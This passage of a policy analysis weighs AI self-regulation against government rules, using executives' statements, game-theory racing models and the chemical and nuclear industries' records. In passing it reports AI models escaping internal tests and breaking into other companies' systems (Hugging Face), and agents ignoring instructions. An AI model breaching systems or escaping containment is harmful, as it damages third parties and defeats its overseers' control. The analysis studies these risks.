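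Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, but he has proposed some outside involvement. In August he suggested that frontier developers share unfinished models with the government so that officials could strengthen critical infrastructure before the models are released. He also said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for its releases, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*.

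### Customers, courts and investors punish unsafe products

Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that companies have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models behave, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Companies are also liable if their systems cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to wait, according to Mathur, in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

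This argument works well for faults that customers notice. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files or spends money without permission will lose business, and can probably fix the fault long before a legislature could write a rule about it.

Customers have much less reason to punish an AI company for harm to other people. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers will be happy with a model that follows instructions, and the hospital has no say in which model the criminal buys. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, when there was no customer to complain. Meta's incentives didn't prevent a similar failure. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay in August.

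Huang relies more on the law. He called the civil and criminal liability that AI companies face "incredible" and said the government should apply the laws it already has. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports that he would shut down a laboratory that truly couldn't contain its experiments. He didn't explain who would decide that a laboratory had lost control, or how they would find out in time.

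Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the damage is done. A victim must show which company caused the harm, and a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Insurers could charge careless companies more before anything goes wrong, but they usually base their prices on past losses, and there is little record of the AI disasters that worry experts most.

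Huang also wants lawmakers to regulate products built on AI instead of the technology. Stanciuc reported that he compared an unready model to an unready car or aircraft engine. But an engine maker needs government certification before airlines can use its engines, so the comparison supports more regulation than Huang wants. Product rules also wouldn't cover a model that escapes during testing.

The evidence from investors is mixed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet Basu also reported that, two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors may doubt that those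 risks are serious, or they may expect other people to bear most of the losses.

If Zuckerberg is right, companies with worse safety records should lose customers, pay more for insurance or find it harder to raise money. Researchers could check this with sales figures, insurance premiums and court records. A clear pattern would support self-regulation for ordinary faults, but it would provide little evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

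### Developers know their systems best

Сизов (2026) reports in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* that Huang called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one at the same September conference. Most of the engineers who can solve it work for AI companies. Fist and colleagues, who favour some new laws, agree that much of the best information about AI research stays inside those companies.

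A regulator would also struggle to keep up with AI. Fist and colleagues report that AI's abilities double every 7 months in software development and every 5 months in cybersecurity. At that pace, if a rule took two years to write, the models it applied to would be about 11 times as capable at software development and 28 times as capable at cybersecurity as the ones its drafters had studied.

Although such rapid progress is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, it is a weak argument against duties that don't depend on technical details. A company can report a break-in within three days however capable its model is, and a regulator can tell that the report is late without understanding how the model works.

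AI companies also know more than officials partly because they choose not to share what they know. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information about how it built and trained GPT-3, but developers now disclose much less. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require companies to report incidents, explain how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and protect whistleblowers. They would still let companies decide how much of their science to publish. The requirements would give officials the information they need most without forcing companies to reveal their methods.

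Even expert developers miss problems, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did before the summer's disclosures. If outside evaluators had the same access as a company's safety staff, researchers could count the serious problems each group found first to measure how much the company's extra knowledge helps.

Technical knowledge also doesn't determine how much risk the public should accept. According to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), Altman told Politico in October that the world should accept some harm in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide for themselves. He expects people to do vastly more good than harm with AI. He may be right, but running an AI company gives him no special authority to make that decision for everyone else.

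### Early rules could fix the wrong practices

Someone who doubts that companies will protect the public might still think that a law written now would make things worse. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He warned that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He thought that even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards could obstruct progress.

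Karnofsky compared AI with nuclear power, where regulators ask operators to estimate a limited set of risks, mainly accidents that damage the reactor core. AI risks are much broader and vaguer. For example, to manage the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a company would want to know which steps AI can make easier, for which people and which weapons. It would also need to know how to recognise a model with that ability and which protections would work. Karnofsky thought it could take decades to develop mature answers for all the risks.

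He therefore wanted companies to develop safety practices the way they develop products, by trying an early version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. The early versions are "if-then commitments", like those in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to put protections in place if a model has certain dangerous abilities. He suggested that critics worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

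All three companies have revised their frameworks more than once, so they have done quite well by the first of those measures. But several of the revisions weakened promises to pause, and a company can produce a new version every year either because it is learning from experience or because it is escaping a burdensome promise. A better measure would be whether the company explains what it learned, and whether it tightens its rules about as often as it loosens them. Anyone can check this by comparing the published versions.

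Trial and error also works only if the errors are survivable. Karnofsky recognised a version of this problem when he wrote that solid evidence about some dangers may not be available until models that clearly pose them exist, and that the risk may already be significant by then. Huang told policymakers in July 2026 not to restrict AI over scenarios that hadn't materialised, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Waiting for the worst scenarios to materialise could mean acting too late.

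The evidence has improved since Karnofsky wrote. In 2024 many of these risks had no real cases to study, but the incidents of summer 2026 showed how AI agents escape from tests, which warnings companies miss, and how long companies take to tell the victims. Detailed rules about biological weapons may still be premature, but that is much harder to argue about rules for reporting escaped agents.

Fist and colleagues, writing in August 2026, were unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harm, partly because the government might carry out the policy badly. They therefore looked for measures that would have few downsides even if the danger turned out to be small. Karnofsky also saw a role for government, and wanted policymakers to encourage the rapid development and constant revision of safety practices. A law can do that by requiring each company to have a framework and letting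 it improve the contents, which is roughly California's approach.

### Regulation could slow the United States against China

Sacks called a possible regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval, while China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Trump likewise describes AI as a race with no second place. If American companies waited and Chinese companies didn't, equally dangerous models might soon come from developers over whom the American public has even less influence.

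The strength of this argument depends on how long a rule would delay American companies and how far ahead they are. A September report from Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A three-month wait for approval would use up most of that lead. A duty to publish a safety framework would take some staff time but need not delay a model. Sacks's objection is therefore reasonable for slow approvals, but not for every kind of safety law.

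Sacks's claim about China is only partly right. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-made content. Those rules probably do little to slow the training of powerful models, so they aren't direct evidence against his claim. Tom's Hardware also reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the safety risks of more capable AI. A Chinese rule or company policy that had delayed a powerful model would be better evidence.

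Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, a short delay would do less harm than Sacks suggests. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly to gain time to manage the risks.

The China argument also makes self-regulation look less reliable. A voluntary two-month pause delays an American company as much as a compulsory one. A voluntary system has some advantage, because companies can pause only for models that worry them, while a regulator might delay safe models too. But if the race is too close for the country to risk delays, companies will also feel pressure not to pause.

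### Rules could protect the largest companies

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve its own interests. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily follow but smaller companies and open-model developers can't. According to Axios, Huang has also suggested that some companies invoke safety to get favourable rules.

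Some people outside the AI industry share part of this suspicion. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many companies' views on safety are sincere but notes that cheaper open models threaten their business. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' requests for a slower pace "very suspicious", Tom's Hardware reported.

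Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn adds that large chains probably find San Francisco's food-safety rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. An exemption helps a company less once it grows large enough to challenge Anthropic, but by then it can presumably afford more safety staff.

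This dispute should be easier to settle than most, because a bill's text shows whom it exempts. Economists could also estimate compliance costs as a share of revenue and, after a few years, check whether fewer new companies enter the market. Anthropic's motives matter less than those results, because a self-interested company can support a good law.

Self-regulation also lets large companies write rules that suit them. Von Thun opposes what he calls a "safety cartel", in which AI companies decide together what counts as safe. He sees the EU's AI Act as an improvement because it involves people outside the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to TechSpot. The plaintiffs call the plan self-serving and say the companies designed it to limit competition.

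Companies that oppose regulation lobby too. Platformer reported that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. People worried about corporate influence therefore have good reason to examine who wrote a rule and who benefits from it, whether it is a statute or an industry accord.

### Governments could misuse their power

Zuckerberg's deeper objection is to concentrated power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he describes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argues that trusting a single power to be benevolent has gone badly in the past. Altman similarly rejects the idea that one San Francisco laboratory should control AI and hand out its benefits, and Sacks thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize".

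As an example, Zuckerberg says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win an unjust case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. This makes sense for a contest between two sides with the same tools. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since one attacker with a capable model might do great harm even if everyone else had one too. To address that danger, Zuckerberg proposes regulating the physical production of harmful materials more tightly, which would give the government more power.

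Platformer objects that he treats safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether people can control the models at all. Distributing agents widely wouldn't help much if they sometimes ignored their instructions.

The export controls of June 2026 are a better reason to worry about government intervention. They led Anthropic to shut off all public access to its latest models, at least temporarily. Huang thought the government was right to focus on national security, but said it should be "very specific about the risk" before setting such controls.

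However, the administration did this with export controls, without a new AI safety law or an AI licensing agency. Rejecting new legislation would leave that power in place. A statute that named the dangerous abilities, set a standard of evidence and let companies appeal to a court could restrict officials more than current law does. A vague statute could restrict them less, and no one can know in advance how a future government would use it.

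## Why might competing companies spend too little on safety?

AI companies have two reasons to spend less on safety than the public would want. First, much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company, so the company gains little by preventing it. Second, a careful company may lose customers to a rival that rushes, even if both would prefer to be careful. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described this second pressure. Showing that companies spend too little now is harder, because nobody has measured how much another billion dollars of safety work would reduce the risk.

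### Harm that falls on other people

In economics, an external cost is harm to people other than those who caused it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles that might have had faulty brakes. The fault endangered both drivers, who could have chosen another car, and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

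A simple model shows how much external costs can matter. Suppose a company that spends nothing on safety has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each billion dollars it spends cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. If s is its safety spending and L is the loss it would bear in a disaster, both in billions of dollars, its total expected cost is:

s + 0.1 × e^(−s) × L

The first term is the safety budget, s. The second is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss, L. The constant e is about 2.718. The company keeps spending until another dollar on safety saves it only a dollar of expected loss, which happens when s equals the natural logarithm of 0.1 × L.

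If the company would lose $50 billion, it spends about $1.6 billion and leaves a 2% risk. If it had to bear society's whole loss of $5,000 billion, it would spend about $6.2 billion and leave a risk of 0.02%. The costs below include the safety budget:

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $5 billion | $500 billion |
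| $1.6 billion | 2% | $2.6 billion | $102 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.5% | $3.2 billion | $28 billion |
| $6.2 billion | 0.02% | $6.2 billion | $7.2 billion |

Raising the safety budget from $1.6 billion to $6.2 billion would make society about $94 billion better off but leave the company $3.6 billion worse off. A company that cares only about profit will therefore spend only $1.6 billion.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on three of them: the starting risk, how well safety spending works, and how much of the loss the company bears. Changing one at a time gives:

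| Assumption | What the company spends | What it would spend if it bore society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $1.6 billion, leaving 2% | $6.2 billion, leaving 0.02% |
| The starting risk is 1% | Nothing, leaving 1% | $3.9 billion, leaving 0.02% |
| Cutting the risk by 63% costs $5 billion | Nothing, leaving 10% | $23 billion, leaving 0.1% |
| The company would lose $500 billion | $3.9 billion, leaving 0.2% | $6.2 billion, leaving 0.02% |

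The company underspends in every row, but by widely varying amounts. When safety work is expensive, the company spends nothing, although that is when society would want the largest budget.

The model also assumes that the company knows the risk and cares only about money. Both assumptions are probably too strong. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company may underestimate the danger and spend less on safety than its own interests require. Many people who run and work for AI companies also care about the effects of their products. Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, and warn that assuming companies behave this way can make them more likely to do so.

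### Why a careful company may still rush

The company in that model has no competitors. When a company has a rival, being careful has another drawback, because safety work takes time and the first company to release a better AI system may win customers the slower one can't get back.

Suppose two companies can each be careful or rush. These invented payoffs are profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents:

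| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 14 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 4 by being careful. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and earn 6 each, although they could have earned 10 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to be careful doesn't help, because A would make even more by rushing if it believed B.

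Now suppose customers can tell which company is careful and prefer to buy from it. They will leave a company that rushes alone, but if both companies rush, the customers have nowhere safer to go:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 9 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 9, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B rushes, A still does better by rushing, but if B is careful, A now earns more by being careful too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each company would be careful if it were sure the other would be, so a pledge can work if the other company believes it. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

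A pledge can also work in the prisoner's dilemma if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If any company that rushed had to pay $5 billion, a company with a careful rival would earn $9 billion by rushing and $10 billion by being careful. If its rival rushed, it would earn $1 billion by rushing and $4 billion by being careful. Each company would earn more by being careful whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such penalty.

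When companies compete repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can partly replace a penalty. In the first table, a company that rushes alone gains an extra $4 billion once. If its rival retaliates by rushing in every later round, both earn $6 billion instead of $10 billion, a loss of $4 billion each per round. Rushing is then profitable only if the company expects, on average, less than one further round.

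But retaliation works only if the rival notices the cheating and can still compete. Askell and colleagues note that very fast AI progress would make the race more like a single-round game, which weakens the reason to cooperate. Such fast progress was a fairly remote possibility when they wrote in 2019, but companies now use AI to do much of their AI research.

They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

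1. Each company trusts the others to be careful.
2. All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
3. A careful company loses little if a rival rushes.
4. A company gains little by rushing alone.
5. All of them lose a lot if everyone rushes.

A close race makes the third and fourth conditions harder to meet, because saving a few weeks can change which company leads. Drug companies also want to launch products quickly, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs too costly for them to sacrifice safety for speed.

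How far the argument applies to AI depends on how valuable it is to be first. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and evidence cited in the 2019 paper suggests that they often do better. The paper's analysis is explicitly limited to more pessimistic cases, in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

### A race with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

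In this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the winner whose AI causes it. Teams still take risks because they dislike losing. Their "enmity", e, measures how much they dislike it, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds a successful AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. Against this, its own AI becomes more dangerous, which matters only in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

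s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions. The teams' knowledge matters too. These chances of disaster come from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so the most capable team possible has an advantage twice as large as a team could get by dropping all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
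|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability.

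The finding about information need not contradict Askell and colleagues' view that transparency builds trust, because the two concern different information. A company has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and a reason to keep its safety promises if it knows the rival is keeping its own. Companies could therefore disclose their safety practices in detail and say less about how capable their next models are. An agreement to limit capabilities would require them to disclose both, so that they would know whether their rivals were staying within the limit.

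The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down. Real companies release one AI model after another, and some safety work improves their products, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that competition can lead teams to make dangerous choices even when they would suffer fully from a disaster. Making companies pay for the harm they cause might therefore not be enough to prevent such choices.

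### What people inside the companies say

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they left when he returned. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued from that experience that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had first-hand knowledge of the company, but they had just lost a bitter dispute with its chief executive.

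In July 2026, people still working at the companies described a similar pressure in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

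The letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. A count based on LinkedIn staff numbers suggests that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore better evidence of the views of many senior people than of most employees.

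Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Altman's comment that pacing would be "in everyone's interest" fits either of the two payoff tables, since both companies earn more in each when both are careful. Reliable checks might be enough if a company wouldn't want to cheat once it knew its rivals were slowing down, but if it still would, the companies also need penalties.

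OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this conflict in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on AI that can improve itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he added that this doesn't mean researchers should collectively speed up AI research greatly. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

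Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he thought broader measures were needed. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI published figures showing that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday. The two posts are consistent, since a company can race while wishing that everyone would stop, but they show that the wish alone changes little.

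Amodei published his own call to slow down six days later. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

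Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei said the second would require companies across the industry to coordinate and, because of legal obstacles, would need government support for some measures. This order makes sense if the companies are in a stag hunt, since evaluators inside each company could give its rivals a reason to believe its pledges. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, evaluators could still detect cheating, but someone would have to punish it.

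Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have urged all frontier developers to agree among themselves immediately on a pacing framework to slow development, in an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But the companies want government help to coordinate, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

Mistrust between the companies' leaders may add to the pressure. Transformer reported that the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each want to be first and think the world is safest if they are. This resembles enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be dangerous can justify taking more risk to prevent it.

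These statements are good evidence that insiders feel competitive pressure, but saying that no company can slow down alone also gives executives an excuse for not slowing down their own. Former employees have less need of that excuse. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). But Benton planned to work on independent evaluations, a career that fits that view.

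### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the same pressure in more commercial terms. According to thezvi, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. It also said that pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, would require the whole industry to act together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported Anthropic's warning that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures.

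Anthropic's cloud contracts make slowing down more expensive. It has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion over several years, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, so if it lost customers by slowing down, its revenue would fall while much of its computing bill stayed the same. Anthropic also has to divide this capacity among safety research, capability research and paying customers.

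Losing ground to rivals seems to hurt a company quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi considers that disappointing by the company's standards and attributes it partly to models that compared poorly with competitors'. But that is still very fast growth, and Anthropic has large cash reserves, so a modest delay would be unlikely to ruin it, even if it may fear falling behind.

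Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. A careless company therefore puts its competitors at risk as well as the public. This gives each company a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, and perhaps to help them by sharing safety methods.

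Not every warning in the prospectus is a prediction. An expert on stock-market listings told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they sell shares. Anthropic's description of its own strategy is more informative, because there the company tells investors what it intends to do.

Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, which would justify racing on safety grounds. Pachocki partly supports this, saying that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to overall AI progress. For example, OpenAI could monitor its models' written reasoning only after it had built models that reason in writing. But Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If he is right,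 safety researchers already have plenty to study, and the need for stronger models is a weak reason to hurry.

### How strong is the argument?

Safety can help sell a product, which reduces underspending but doesn't eliminate it. If each dollar of safety spending brought the company in the first model 50 cents of extra profit, it would spend $2.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, and the remaining risk would fall from 2% to 1%. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, but they are unlikely to compete on protections against rare disasters that mostly harm other people.

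Liability could do more because it can make the company bear other people's losses. Transformer highlighted a proposal by Gabriel Weil to treat AI companies like keepers of wild animals, who generally have to pay for the harm their animals cause even if they were careful. In the first model, a company worth $2 trillion that expected to lose everything in a disaster would spend $5.3 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.05%, which is close to what society would want.

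However, this works only if managers expect the company to have to pay. CBS News reported that Anthropic has told investors it may not be able to insure itself adequately against such claims. Liability also gives a company worth $2 trillion no more reason to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $2 trillion one, and no court could compensate anyone after a disaster that killed everyone.

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves alone. OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next one in November, though its prospectus had presented pacing as a job for the whole industry. But a company acting alone may be able to sustain only short delays. Anthropic's delay was at least six weeks, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

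Low spending does not by itself prove underinvestment. If the starting risk in the first model were 0.01%, even a company that bore society's whole $5,000 billion loss would be right to spend nothing, because the first dollar of safety work would prevent only 50 cents of expected harm. Anthropic's safety share of 6% of R&D compute could therefore be too low, about right or too high, depending on how large the danger is and how well the research works.

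Companies may also underspend by mistake. thezvi thinks it would be in the leading developers' own interest to move more resources into alignment and safety work. If so, they might do it if they had better information, without any agreement or law. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach although no new law required it to, which suggests that it had misjudged its own interests. But the breach also made carelessness more damaging to OpenAI's reputation, so the change fits the external-cost explanation too.

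Evaluators with access to companies' records could test the racing argument more directly by checking whether companies shorten safety tests, skip planned protections or overrule safety staff more often when a rival is about to release a model. If companies took the same care whatever their rivals were doing, the case that competition causes underinvestment would be much weaker.

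## How has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

Nuclear power in the United States probably has the best record of self-regulation, but its industry inspectors work alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. The chemical industry's early programme was not backed by a regulator in this way, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. In aviation, the government let Boeing's own staff certify much of the 737 MAX, and important safety information did not reach the regulator before two crashes killed 346 people. AI companies' arrangements are closer to the early chemical programme than to the nuclear one.

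### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

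The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste but no minimum amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members for persistent violations, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

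The companies that joined polluted more than average for their branch of the industry. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress, but the programme doesn't seem to have caused it. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen" to look careful.

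It is less clear that membership slowed companies down. When each company was compared with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left during those years, so this comparison relied on little data. Later estimates that account for which companies chose to join suggest that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants between 1988 and 2001.

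Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants, a fall of about 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

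The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies respond mainly to their own losses. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment, injure its workers and stop production, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Advice from other members helps a company that already wants to avoid explosions, but it doesn't give the company a reason to spend money on its neighbours' health.

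The chemical industry later made its Responsible Care programme stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and outside verification of a security programme. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

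But certification doesn't seem to have helped much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after the change, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but emissions are easier to measure. One likely reason is that the certifiers checked a company's management system, and a company can have good paperwork and still pollute heavily. The White House AI accord's audits of company controls have a similar weakness.

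Responsible Care did help chemical companies by reducing the harm they suffered from each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme existed. Companies can therefore get the protection they want from self-regulation without the public getting cleaner air.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

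In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that run American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the classic account of how INPO changed the industry. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that an event at any nuclear plant would affect every other plant.

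INPO visits each plant about every two years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote. A full review typically takes 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller team visits between full reviews. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other nuclear companies, so they know how a well-run plant works. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and judge the plant against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings directly to the company's chief executive.

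Between visits, INPO monitors operating data and sends each plant's leaders a summary twice a quarter. Companies must also report problems, and they must report the most urgent ones within six INPO business days. If a problem could occur elsewhere, INPO can issue recommendations that every member must act on. This work costs about $110 million a year and employs about 375 people, including staff on loan.

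INPO can't fine anyone, but a company with a poor score has several reasons to improve:

- **Embarrassment.** The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes how INPO grades all the plants before a conference of the companies' chief executives.
- **Insurance.** INPO gives its reports to the industry's mutual insurer. A plant's rating affects its premiums and coverage, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former nuclear executive.
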